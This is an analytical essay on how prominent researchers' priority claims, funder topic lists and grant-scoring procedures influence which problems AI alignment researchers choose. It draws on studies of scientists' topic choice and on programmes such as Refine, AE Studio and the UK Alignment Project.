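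Wentworth's second explanation is psychological. Carol gets far enough into a problem to see the difficult part, sees no way to start on it, and turns to something easier almost without noticing. She then justifies the switch, for instance by saying that the easier version will still be useful. Wentworth adds that companies also favor some claims over others. A chief executive who wants to build powerful AI quickly will tend to endorse whichever respected thinker's view seems to allow it. If Wentworth is right, some claims about urgency become prominent because they suit companies.

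The two explanations make it reasonable to say emphatically that a neglected problem is the one that matters. Soares was arguing for a problem that researchers tend to leave by default, and a mild statement might not be enough to overcome that tendency. Christiano's 2018 remark, by contrast, favoured a problem that most of the field's researchers were already working on.

Neither Soares nor Wentworth wanted people to leave interpretability. Soares endorsed it but thought its goals were too modest. Wentworth said in the comments on his post that with about ten times as much time, the field might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems. A newcomer who followed prominent people's opinions would therefore have heard that interpretability was too ambitious, that it was not ambitious enough, and that it was among the few things worth doing.

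### How forceful claims can backfire

Wentworth linked to older arguments that most researchers were choosing easier problems to avoid the hard ones, and did not try to prove it himself. He apologised for being unfair, and compared his treatment of the researchers he was criticising to telling a child "quiet please, the grownups are talking". He also wrote that people who avoid a hard problem will always find another rationalisation if someone argues them out of the first. This makes his claim difficult to correct, because a good reason for choosing an easier problem looks the same as a rationalisation.

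One reviewer called the post "anti-helpful on net" and said it was wrong about checkable facts, including the technical background of MATS fellows. This reviewer thought much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was people sensibly choosing problems they could make progress on. A second reviewer found his explanations insightful but thought people can also do great alignment research by following well-developed curiosity, without aiming at one big problem.

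Leo Gao argued from the history of AI. Many language researchers dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching that avoided the real problem of meaning, but the networks turned out to be a large part of the answer. When OpenAI released GPT-2, nobody could tell whether a model that wrote stories about unicorns was a step towards general intelligence or a curiosity. Researchers today may be equally unable to tell which modest-looking safety work leads to the hard problem. Another commenter thought Alice had given up too early. People can make a problem look impossible by stopping at the first obstacle, and objections to a complete solution don't rule out a patchwork of partial ones.

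A commenter whom MIRI had supported said that MIRI's warnings made the hard problem less attractive to work on than if it had said nothing. According to the commenter, when MIRI in effect declared defeat on its own research, many people concluded that all such research was doomed. MIRI's extreme pessimism could also lead people to think that nothing would help if MIRI was right, so they might as well assume it was wrong.

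Wentworth wrote that ordinary science undergraduates lack the skill to make headway on the core problems, and that the field should recruit people at about the level of physicists with a doctorate. This goes beyond saying that a problem matters most, since it tells many readers that they can't help. One physics PhD student replied, asking how to find out whether they had anything to contribute. The student's only lead was to apply to MATS, which now sounded like "a great way to end up doing streetlight research". Wentworth had interested the kind of person he wanted to recruit, but had made the most accessible way into the field look like a mistake without offering another.

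Experienced colleagues can misread forceful claims too. Replying to the Google DeepMind statement, Ngo wrote that everyone seemed to have "given up", and that the next generation might abandon fundamental science before learning what it was. Shah answered that many people believe that modest improvements can greatly reduce the risk, and that nearly all progress happens that way. He had also taken Ngo to mean that everyone would die without a deep theory of intelligence. Ngo denied this and put the chance of catastrophe below 50 per cent, which surprised Shah. Ngo then corrected his comment and said that each of them had been reacting to a more extreme position than the other held.

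Soares was more careful than Wentworth in this respect. He praised everyone whose plan he criticised, warned that most of his dialogues were with imaginary versions of them, and said that a person who attempts the wrong problem is no more to blame than one who attempts nothing. He still did not soften his claim that most of the field was working on the wrong things.

### After the December 2025 statement

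The statement can't have caused Nanda's own change of mind, because he had already stopped hoping to reverse-engineer models completely when Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025. The team says it changed course gradually over the previous year.

The label "pragmatic interpretability" caught on quickly. Arb Research lists it as a separate agenda in the review it published that same month. This doesn't mean any researchers had changed topic, since a reviewer can put existing projects under a new heading. The people named there include the philosopher David Chalmers and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a blog post is unlikely to have changed what either of them researches.

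Ambitious work also continued. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, posted on 5 December, links to the statement. Another post that links to it, from January 2026, presents models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody has yet interpreted. Google DeepMind's team had advised people to hold projects on very small models to a high standard, because the findings may not apply to large ones.

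Some academics were making similar demands. Orgad, Barez and colleagues write in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that the field has grown rapidly, and that concern is growing that much of its work has had little practical effect. They want research to be judged by whether it helps someone outside interpretability make a decision. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that such standards will gradually replace the goal of understanding. It argues that looking inside a model takes extra effort, yet the results have to compete with those of simpler methods that don't, so the projects that survive are those that score well, whether or not anyone has learned how the model works. The post also says that the pragmatic view has become more common lately, but this is one reader's impression, not a count of researchers.

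None of these reactions identifies a researcher who dropped a project because of the statement. ARENA's final projects would be a better place to look, because Segerie's figure of 14 out of 16 provides a baseline. A fall in that share after December 2025 would suggest that newcomers had moved, though mentors changing topic could cause the same fall even if no student had read the statement.

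## Experiments and natural experiments on attention and research choice

A fall in interpretability's share of ARENA projects could have several causes. Telling them apart requires an experiment that changes one factor and leaves the rest alone, or a natural experiment, in which an event does this by chance. Political scientists have run experiments on whether warnings about one AI risk make the public care less about others. Economists have used deaths and grant competitions to learn what makes biomedical researchers switch topics.

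### Extinction warnings and present harms

After public warnings in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction, critics said the warnings drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing. An editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, quotes the editorial and asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and how they are connected.

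*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines whether talk of extinction caused the effects that critics blame on it, and whether those effects distract anyone from present harms. For example, the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in AI investment, and investment doesn't necessarily stop anyone from dealing with present harms. The paper concedes that talk of extinction could distract people somewhat if it is very abstract, deals only with systems that don't exist yet, and explicitly plays down current harms.

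Late in 2023 a LessWrong user checked measures of attention, such as web searches, for signs that the warnings had distracted people from present harms, and concluded that they probably hadn't. This kind of check is weak evidence by itself, because interest in everything to do with AI jumped after ChatGPT. Attention to present harms could have grown and still have been lower than it would have been without the warnings.

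An experiment can deal with this problem because everyone takes part at the same time. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, as a cause of harm today, or as beneficial, and then said how worried they were about various risks. The experiments had 10,800 participants, according to a post by Hoes quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. People also worried more about bias, misinformation and job losses than about catastrophe.

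Hoes concluded in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of attention to present ones. The LessWrong post goes further and says that people should generally assume claims of such distraction are false. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, takes the experiments as evidence against a simple effect on individuals, but adds that they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the agendas of institutions.

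### Worry and working hours

The experiments measured concern among members of the public. People can easily become more worried about one problem without becoming less worried about another, but a researcher who spends her whole week on alignment can't also spend it on value corruption. Even if AI safety researchers had given the same answers as the public, this would show only that they still cared about the other problem, as Christiano did in 2018.

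A prioritisation claim also compares problems. Calling problems "much less urgent" explicitly ranks them lower, whereas a headline that AI could end civilisation doesn't rank biased software as less important. The prioritisation claim is closer to the case in which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* expects some distraction. The public also already knew and cared about job losses, so a few headlines were unlikely to make people forget them. But a newcomer to AI safety may never have heard of value corruption, and Dai worried that such a person would never look into it.

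A claim about one problem can also bring more researchers to another problem while reducing that problem's share of the field. Suppose 90 researchers work on a popular problem and 10 on a neglected one. A prominent claim about the popular problem then brings 100 more people into the field, and 95 of them choose it. The neglected problem now has 15 researchers, but its share of the field has dropped from 10 to 7.5 per cent. The claim seems to have helped the neglected problem if we count researchers, and to have harmed it if we compare shares. Neither measure is enough to tell whether the claim discouraged people from working on the neglected problem, because that depends on how many would have worked on it without the claim.

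### What happened after leading scientists died

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied how prominent scientists affect what others work on. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. A death, particularly a sudden one, removes a leading scientist for reasons unrelated to how promising the topic is.

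To define a subfield, they started with a paper that the scientist had published as head of a laboratory in the five years before death. They then used PubMed, a database of biomedical research, to find other articles on the same subject. PubMed matches articles by keywords, titles and abstracts, without using citations or collaborations. Ira Herskowitz, a biologist who died in 2003, had 12 such papers. For one of them, about how yeast forms spores, PubMed found 72 related articles.

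To find comparisons for each subfield, Azoulay and colleagues looked for papers from the same journal and year, with similar numbers of authors and citations, whose senior author was about the same age, equally eminent and still alive. One match for the yeast paper was a study of hepatitis C. The matching gave them 3,076 subfields that had lost a leading scientist and 31,142 that had not. Before the deaths, publication in the two groups had followed similar trends.

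After a scientist's death, former collaborators published about 21 per cent less in the subfield than expected from the comparison, excluding papers co-authored with the scientist. Everyone else published 8.6 per cent more, and after five years this increase offset the collaborators' decline. Most of the growth came from people who had hardly worked in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere, and their papers were unusually influential. The number of outsiders' papers among the most cited 1 per cent in all of biomedicine rose by about 38 per cent.

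Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the leaders had been keeping outsiders away from money and journals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and another three edited journals. Azoulay's team thinks outsiders didn't want to challenge such an eminent person. Outsiders' output rose by about 13 per cent after the death of a scientist in the more cited half of the group, but by only about 4 per cent, which could be chance, after the death of one in the less cited half. It also seemed to rise less where the researchers left behind were a close-knit group, or where the scientist's collaborators sat on funding panels. As the team points out, these comparisons are correlations, so they support the explanation without proving it.

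This is good evidence that a prominent person can affect other people's choice of topic without controlling their money. But the effect is almost the reverse of the one Dai feared, because the leaders kept outsiders away from the leaders' subjects instead of drawing them in. After a leader died, outsiders didn't publish more in total but took time from other subfields, which had presumably benefited while the leader was alive.

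The collaborators are a closer match for students and fellows in AI safety, since they had been publishing in the leader's area and published less in it once the leader was gone. That fits the idea that a mentor keeps people working on a topic. But losing a mentor also means losing advice, equipment and a share in the next grant, so the drop doesn't show that the collaborators had deferred to the mentor's ranking of problems.

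Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure, and suggest that people may move more freely in fields where researchers work alone or in very small groups. This describes much of AI safety outside the companies, where an independent researcher who disagrees with a famous one can post her objections the same day without persuading an editor. But a field with a few hundred people on a topic, many of whom know one another, looks more like the close-knit subfields that outsiders were slower to enter. Azoulay and colleagues also note that gatekeeping may help a field early on, because people make cumulative progress when they share assumptions and methods.

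### The price of a new topic

The NIH mostly lets biomedical scientists propose their own topics, but it also offers sums of roughly $2–3 million for research on narrow subjects such as brain tumours in children. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these offers to estimate how much money it takes to change what a scientist works on.

Myers compared the size of each offer with how closely its topic matched a scientist's earlier work, and looked at who applied. Suppose a scientist ignores a large offer for a distant topic but applies for a smaller one close to her own. The difference between the two amounts gives some idea of how much extra money she would need to change direction. Large offers also attract more competitors, which puts some people off, so Myers estimated how many rivals each scientist would expect. Otherwise he would have underestimated how much scientists care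 about money.

Myers's summary *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019) estimates that changing a scientist's work by 30 per cent would cost roughly $4 million, far more than the NIH awards through any of its common grants. Myers's lecture slides, *The Economics of Science* (2024), give an elasticity of about 0.1, so a 10 per cent increase in expected funding would change what a scientist studies by about 1 per cent. Closeness to earlier work mattered much more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the closest 1 per cent had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

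It isn't clear how long such a change lasts. Myers wrote in 2019 that the winners' new direction faded after four to five years, but in his 2024 slides he answered "yes" to whether redirection persists. If the earlier account is right, a funder who wants people to stay on a neglected problem has to keep paying.

At prices close to these, the British alignment fund, which offers at most £1 million in cash per project, would mainly attract people whose work was already close to alignment. But the prices come from biologists with years of specialist training, a laboratory and staff. An applicant to MATS may have finished only one project and need no equipment beyond a laptop, and a ten-week stipend can be enough to determine her topic. Many alignment researchers also have skills that transfer easily between topics. For example, someone who can train a sparse autoencoder can probably train a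 classifier. Money and prominent opinions could therefore both influence alignment researchers much more than biologists, especially early in their careers.

Concentrated funding also gives independent AI safety researchers more reason to pay attention to what funders call urgent. They have few funders to try, whereas a biologist who ignores a targeted offer can still ask the NIH to pay for her own idea.

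The terms of a grant could also affect what researchers study. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered US academics hypothetical grants with randomly chosen terms and asked how each would change their research. Longer grants made them more willing to take risks, but only if they already had tenure. If AI safety researchers respond similarly, a longer grant may not persuade someone on savings and temporary contracts to take up metaphilosophy unless she also believes she could find work afterwards.

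### What researchers lose by moving

Even a researcher who wants to change topic may do worse work afterwards. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Ryan Hill and colleagues analysed millions of papers and patents and found that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new work had. They call this the pivot penalty.

In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a reviewer of an earlier version praised the data but thought the paper said too little about the benefits of pivoting. The reviewer also suggested other explanations for the penalty, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer, and questioned the use of journals rather than fields to analyse researchers' work. These doubts matter more in AI safety, where a lot of research appears as blog posts that are missing from citation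 databases. Citations are also a poor guide to the value of work on a neglected problem, because there are few researchers to cite it.

Researchers will probably still lose some productivity when they move, and this affects who should move. In the earlier calculation, alignment had a weight of 10 and 20 researchers, while value corruption had a weight of 1 and none. If one of the 20 leaves, alignment loses about 0.49. If she is as productive as before, she adds 0.69 on value corruption, so the move is worth making. If she is only half as productive, she adds about 0.41 and should have stayed. She should stay if moving would reduce her productivity by more than about 37 per cent. Christiano's reason for staying with his own problem, the intuition he had built up, makes sense in these terms.

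A newcomer gives up much less by choosing a neglected problem, so these estimates support directing appeals for such problems at people who haven't specialised yet. They also suggest that a discouraging claim does most of its harm to the same people. If it sends a student towards a popular problem at 22, the difficulty of switching may keep her there at 32, when she knows enough to disagree with the claim.

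### A direct test

The best direct test of the worry would study people who are about to choose a research topic. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) is a partial model for such an experiment. To see how AI experts reacted to different arguments for AI safety, it randomly assigned them to read one of four texts: a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a warning by Bill Joy that focuses on other technologies, an extract from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, or a *WIRED* article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. A test of prioritisation claims would also have to track what participants went on to study.

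A training programme could send its applicants an introduction to several research problems before they chose mentors. Everyone would get the same descriptions, mentors and stipends, but the last paragraph would vary at random:

- One group would read no comparison between the problems.
- Another would read that alignment is the most urgent problem and that the others are much less urgent.
- A third would read the same ranking with rough numbers, including how many people already work on each problem and where the next person might do the most good.

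Half of a ranking's readers would see a well-known researcher's name on it, and the other half would see no name. If only the signed version changed people's choices, deference would be the likely reason. Unlike with the British fund, the places and the money couldn't explain a difference between the groups, because both would be the same for everyone.

The programme should record whether applicants open a longer reading on a neglected problem, which mentors they apply to, and what they work on two years later. If a claim changed how applicants ranked the problems but not which mentors they applied to, that would support the rival hypothesis that jobs and mentors determine what researchers study. If the version with numbers did no harm, the extra wording that Dai wanted from Christiano would be worth the effort.

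The test needs a large sample. Suppose 10 per cent of applicants would normally apply to work on a neglected problem and a claim cuts this to 5 per cent. The programme would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A cut from 10 to 7 per cent would require about 1,350 in each. MATS had about 2,200 applicants in summer 2026, or 1,100 per group, so a test on one cohort could detect a large effect but could miss a moderate one. If the test included only the 120 or so applicants who received offers, it could easily miss the effect even if the claim drove everyone away from the neglected problem. It is easier to study whether people open a reading, because more of them would do it. About 350 people in each group would be enough to detect a fall from 40 to 30 per cent.

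Applicants also talk to one another, so some of those who read no ranking would hear about it from friends, which would shrink the difference between the groups. Assigning whole courses or local discussion groups to one version would reduce this problem but require even more people. The experiment also raises an ethical problem, because it would discourage some newcomers from work that may be important. The experimenters could show everyone the other versions afterwards, but this would spoil the comparison two years later. Few people would object if they instead gave some applicants, chosen at random, an additional argument for working on a neglected problem. That would show whether advice can change what newcomers choose to study at all, though encouragement and discouragement may not have equally strong effects.

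An experiment on applicants would miss the claims that reach researchers through funders. A separate experiment could ask grant reviewers to score the same proposals after reading different statements about priorities. There are few such reviewers, but each can score many proposals. Another experiment could use the method that Myers and Tham used, and ask researchers to choose between hypothetical fellowships that differ at random in topic, length, mentor, stipend and whether a respected person calls the topic urgent. Their choices would show how much extra stipend it takes to make up for the lack of that endorsement.

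Funders could learn about research choice from real decisions, without running an experiment. Myers compared NIH applicants whose proposals had scored equally well but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget limits. A funder of AI safety research could similarly compare applicants just above and just below its funding cutoff, checking a few years later what each group was studying. A fellowship programme could compare the later work of fellows whose mentor dropped out at short notice with that of fellows whose mentor stayed. Neither comparison would isolate the effect of a public claim, but they would show how much a researcher's choice depends on the grant and how much on the mentor.

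## Programmes built to support neglected approaches

Anyone who thinks a field is missing ideas can fund the missing work directly instead of waiting for prominent researchers to word their claims more carefully. Since 2022, an AI company, a consultancy and a British government institute have tried to widen the range of alignment approaches this way. Refine, an incubator, was the smallest of these programmes and the only one whose organiser said publicly that it had missed its target.

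### An incubator for new agendas

Conjecture, an AI company in London, ran a programme called Refine in 2022. Its organiser, Adam Shimi, wanted more researchers like Christiano, Kosoy and Wentworth, who had each developed their own research agenda, rather than more staff for existing agendas. He looked for very resourceful people whose thinking was unusual in the field, and accepted five.

In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (November 2022), Shimi scored the results 0 out of 5 against his target. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. One was still working out an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted more training before working on alignment.

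By looser standards, Refine did well. Its participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and every participant said the programme had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Established researchers told Shimi that the participants understood the alignment problem deeply. Many programmes would have reported only these results. Shimi doesn't say what Refine cost, so it is hard to judge whether these results were worth the money.

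Five people are too few to show that incubators can't work. Even if an excellent programme turned one in ten participants into founders of new agendas, a group of five would produce none 59 per cent of the time. Shimi also did the count only a few weeks after the programme ended.

His account of what went wrong is more informative than the score. He had advertised on websites and in chat groups used by effective altruists and rationalists, the communities that many AI safety researchers come from, so the applicants resembled one another, and linguists and sociologists were unlikely to apply. He also thought he should have put more weight on choosing people who wanted to start conceptual alignment work at once, could cope with the strain of independent research, had their own ideas and learned from mistakes. Each participant needed to improve in at least one of these areas. He would also have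 begun with an overview of existing research and exercises in finding its flaws. Without that grounding, mentors spent a lot of effort making participants' ideas relevant to alignment.

Two of these remedies conflict. Someone who already wants to start on conceptual alignment work has probably read the same blogs as everyone else in the field, whereas a sociologist who hasn't read them would need time to decide whether she wants to do it. An organiser who wants to use both remedies would have to run a much longer programme.

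Shimi decided against a second round of Refine, partly because MATS was already training alignment researchers and seemed open to some of Refine's ideas, though it placed its fellows with mentors who had their own agendas. He had also come to doubt Refine's aim, because training people to find new directions leaves the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to the next generation. He thought this could be the right choice if there were plenty of time or if he had no plan himself. But he had a plan, which he considered more neglected than training newcomers, so he went back to his own research.

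AFFINE, a later programme, takes a similar approach. It is an intensive alignment seminar that focuses on finding new ways to frame the alignment problem, and its participants largely teach one another.

### A research group built on neglected ideas

AE Studio, a technology consultancy, chose to research neglected approaches itself. The company explains in *The Neglected Approaches Approach* (2023) that it originally put its consulting profits into brain-computer interfaces, which it hoped would make people capable enough to solve problems like alignment. When it came to expect advanced AI sooner, alignment seemed more urgent, so it moved this money from one neglected approach to several others in alignment research.

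AE Studio's argument for its agenda resembles Soares's call for a hundred unrelated approaches. The company says on its website that the field's talent and money are concentrated on a handful of agendas, and that it takes "many shots on goal", each with only a small chance of mattering. The research group says grants now fund its work.

*The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, an entry in Shallow Review's survey of research agendas, describes how the group chooses projects. Its staff look for good ideas that others have overlooked, work with theorists who could use engineers, and build prototypes. They favour methods with a "negative alignment tax". An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up to make a system safer, so a method with a negative tax makes the system both safer and more capable. Developers would have a commercial reason to adopt such a method, but favouring these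 methods also means that the projects will all fail if no method of this kind can align a very powerful AI. Critch and Dai would probably add that such methods could bring deployment closer.

Shallow Review estimates that the agenda has about 15 full-time workers and lists three papers. One aims to make AI agents more honest by getting them to represent themselves and others in overlapping ways. Another applies ideas from mechanics to language models, and the third examines models' reports of having subjective experience. The group set out to find the rare approach that turns out to matter, but three papers can't show whether it has found one.

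### What alignment researchers said about coverage

In 2024 AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. Its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that respondents generally disagreed that alignment research was on track to solve the problem before AGI, and that current research covered the plausible approaches well.

The same people rated interpretability and testing models for dangerous behaviour as the most promising research directions, and theoretical work as the least. This is consistent with their view that the field had gaps, since someone can believe that good approaches are missing without favouring the unpopular ones that already exist. AE Studio didn't ask which direction the next researcher should work on.

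Respondents predicted one another's ratings of research directions quite accurately, but they misjudged one another's timelines. Most did not expect AGI within five years, yet thought most of their colleagues did. A mistake like this could discourage slow research. A researcher might avoid a problem that needs ten years because she expects to have to defend the choice, even though most of her colleagues privately think there is time. Views on timelines may have changed a lot since 2024.

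Some written answers bear directly on deference. AE Studio used a language model to summarise them, then drew what it called opinionated conclusions. One was that respondents saw the field as small, insular and "overly influenced by a few thought leaders".

The sample has limits. AE Studio recruited almost everyone through online forum posts, and most respondents were under 30. To encourage participation, it offered to donate $40 to charity for each respondent who was doing alignment research on a grant. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* that the donations came to $3,720, enough for 93 people. Someone who wanted to work on a neglected problem but never found funding would not have counted towards the donations, though their opinion about gaps in the field would have been especially useful.

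The company also had an interest in the answers, which it disclosed, and it published the anonymised data so that others could check its analysis. It took the respondents' poor opinion of the field's coverage as support for neglected approaches. But they also gave low ratings to theoretical work, a category that the company thought would include most of its own ideas, and it warned that these ratings reflected only the "idiosyncratic set of current alignment researchers". That warning is fair, but it also applies to the result about coverage, because the same researchers answered both questions.

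AE Studio surveyed effective altruists at the same time. A commenter on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, who had results from much larger samples, said that AE Studio had overstated its finding that effective altruists consider AI risk less promising than global health or animal welfare. The criticism doesn't contradict the alignment researchers' answers, but AE Studio recruited both groups in much the same way.

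AE Studio now claims on its website that under 10 per cent of alignment researchers expect current methods to solve alignment by the time AGI arrives. If the figure comes from this survey, it applies to people who answered a forum post in 2024. The rest did not necessarily expect the methods to fail, because the scale had a middle option.

### What funders list and what they leave out

A funder can reach far more people than an incubator, and usually starts by publishing a list of topics. The list is a claim about which problems deserve priority, and the funder backs it with money. Its effect on neglected problems depends on how the funder treats applicants whose topics aren't on it.

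In his undated call for proposals, Christiano admits a bias towards topics he considers important and lists 20 directions, which he says are by no means exhaustive. Some come from his own research, such as amplification, which means using many fairly capable AIs to build a better one. But he also says he chose directions likely to be neglected, and that he expects to fund work outside the usual paradigms of machine learning or people with unusual backgrounds. In one entry he asks for plausible alignment failures that nobody has discussed, and in another for more precise arguments that a given approach won't work. Somebody worried about value corruption could have applied by presenting it as an undiscussed failure. Open entries like this let a biased evaluator fund ideas he hasn't had himself, although he still decides which are good.

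Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, published a much larger call in 2025. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, it said it expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, on anything from small grants for using AI models to seed money for new organisations. *TAIS RFP Research Areas* (2025) describes 21 topics, which Open Philanthropy drew up with its technical advisers. Stars mark the funder's favourites, one of which covers both jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and unintentional misalignment. Daggers mark topics for which proposals would have to meet a high standard, and the funder advised applicants to avoid these if they had a choice.

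The stars and daggers save applicants from wasting weeks on a proposal the funder doesn't want. They also pass one group's ranking on to everyone considering applying, including people who would have ranked the topics differently. The funder can still support a proposal on a daggered topic, but it may rarely find out how good such proposals would have been, because it has asked people not to write them.

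Other funders have explicit rules about unlisted topics. The Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* page limits funding to four focus areas. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines offers up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety research on models that anyone can download, and calls its list of topics "non-exhaustive on purpose". Coefficient Giving's call for AI governance research excludes work that isn't likely to have major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI, though the funder notes that its staff disagree with one another on many points.

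### Sixty projects from eight hundred applications

The Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), explicitly aimed to widen the field. In the introduction to its research agenda, the project says it deliberately focused on areas that the AI safety community "currently underrates".

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sorts topics by academic discipline, so that economists or mathematicians can go straight to the questions they could help with. The institute also welcomes proposals on unlisted topics. It says that some areas, such as scalable oversight, got more detail because its own staff and collaborators had worked on them. Scalable oversight means supervising an AI whose work people can't easily check, often by having AIs debate each other. The institute tells readers not to treat the amount of detail as a sign of importance, but it is still easier to write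 a proposal on a topic that comes with a long list of ready-made questions.

Every proposal must address either how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even if they attempt them, or how to design systems that don't attempt them. This is close to the distinction between control and alignment in the narrow sense. The problem of a well-meaning AI gradually distorting its users' values doesn't obviously fit either challenge. The fund therefore restricts which problems it supports much more than which methods.

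The first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at most 7.5 per cent of the total. The grantees work in fields such as mathematics, economics and cognitive science. One team, led by economists at Yale and MIT, will apply the theory of incentives to controlling AI systems. Another, at Stanford, is testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. A third grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who was already prominent. The fund attracted the outsiders that Refine couldn't, probably because it advertised to universities and offered up to £1 million.

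UK AISI's *How to apply* sets out five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use, and whether the team is likely to deliver. To count as innovative, a project must go beyond incremental improvements, but it also needs clear objectives and methods, tangible outputs and a team with a track record. The economists can meet all of these because their methods are new to alignment but well tested in economics. Someone proposing to study metaphilosophy would score well on innovation but badly on most of the other criteria. Shortlisted applicants spent four weeks improving their proposals with a sponsor from the programme. This would help an unfamiliar idea, but only once it had been shortlisted.

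By August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was reporting that more than £27 million had been awarded, about £450,000 per project. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. The company says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it wants to support conceptual approaches that people can pursue outside the leading AI companies. It also said that its money would not influence the choice of projects, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

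Grantees are normally paid monthly after reaching agreed milestones, and write a final report. These checks can show whether a team did what it promised, but not whether the fund made neglected approaches less neglected. That would require finding out what the grantees and the more than 700 unsuccessful applicants work on a few years from now.

### Letting one convinced evaluator decide

Evaluators often disagree about unusual proposals, so how a funder combines their opinions matters as much as its list of topics. Suppose three evaluators each give four proposals a score out of 10. Each proposal costs £100,000, and the funder has £300,000 to spend.

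| Proposal | Evaluator A | Evaluator B | Evaluator C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability tool | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7.3 |
| Test for deception | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7.0 |
| Robustness study | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6.3 |
| Value corruption study | 10 | 2 | 3 | 5.0 |

A funder who uses the average score funds the first three. If each evaluator can instead spend £100,000 independently, A funds the value corruption study, B the interpretability tool and C the test for deception. The robustness study is then no longer funded, even though every evaluator gave it at least a 6.

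This is a worse result by the scores, but they may be misleading because the scale stops at 10. Suppose A thinks the value corruption study could do 60 units of good and the other proposals about 7. A still can't score it above 10. If A could write 60, and B and C kept their scores of 2 and 3, the average would be 21.7, about three times that of the next best proposal. So the ceiling distorts the result more than the averaging does. But if the funder removed the ceiling, A could always outvote B and C by writing an enormous number. A personal budget prevents this because, to fund this project, A has to give up every other project A likes.

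In regranting, a funder typically gives several people a budget each and lets them make grants without persuading a committee. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to a few large donors, has a more elaborate procedure. Its advisers estimate how much good each additional sum would do if given to each applicant, and revise their estimates after discussing them. The donors decide how much to rely on each adviser. A computer program then simulates the advisers taking turns to give small sums, each to the applicant that the adviser thinks would use it best. The advisers don't have to agree, so one enthusiastic adviser can win money for an applicant whom the others would reject.

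Each funder in the Alignment Project may score applications by its own criteria. This could similarly protect unpopular proposals if one funder can pay for a project that the others turn down, but the published procedure doesn't specify whether it can.

Relying on one enthusiast also makes it easier to fund bad work. If ten evaluators each have an independent 5 per cent chance of badly overrating a worthless proposal, the chance that at least one will do so is about 40 per cent. A majority would almost never make that mistake. If a small grant is wasted, the funder loses only the money, but if a project could do harm, for instance by making AI more dangerous, it makes sense to let a single sceptical evaluator block it.

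These procedures can preserve only disagreements that already exist among the evaluators. If all three evaluators trained in the same programmes and rely on the same experts, they will all give the value corruption study a low score and none will champion it. The study also needs someone to apply for funding. Christiano said in 2018 that he would be happy to fund such work, but Dai still knew of nobody doing it full time.

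### Why the money might do more good elsewhere

Researchers may neglect an approach because they have looked at it and found it unpromising. Two of Refine's five participants ended up fairly close to established approaches after thinking hard about alignment, and the problem itself may have led them there. But they had also spent the programme getting feedback from people with established views, so their choices aren't independent evidence. The low ratings for theoretical work in the 2024 survey are ambiguous too. AE Studio suspects that researchers prefer interpretability and testing because the results are tangible, measurable and prestigious, but it doesn't report asking them about their motives.

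It is also hard to tell whether an idea is new. Shimi alone decided which ideas were radically different, and another judge might have given Refine a point or two. A panel judging hundreds of proposals faces the same difficulty, and will tend to recognise novelty most easily when it comes from a respected discipline.

A more serious objection is that a new approach may take too long. If it needs five years before anyone can apply it to an advanced model, it is worth little if that model arrives in three, and the money could have gone to a team that was ready to start. But a neglected approach does not have to be slow, and a funder who can't tell when advanced AI will arrive has reason to keep some long projects going.

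Funders can also support an unpopular approach with one large grant. In July 2026 a nonprofit called Resolution announced $160 million from Coefficient Giving, whose chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). The same money would pay for about 280 projects at the Alignment Project's average per project. Resolution relies heavily on theory, which AE Studio's respondents had rated the least promising kind of work, and aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. If theoretical research needs a critical mass of people before it achieves much, as some methods in Kitcher's model do, one large grant could do more for it than hundreds of small ones.

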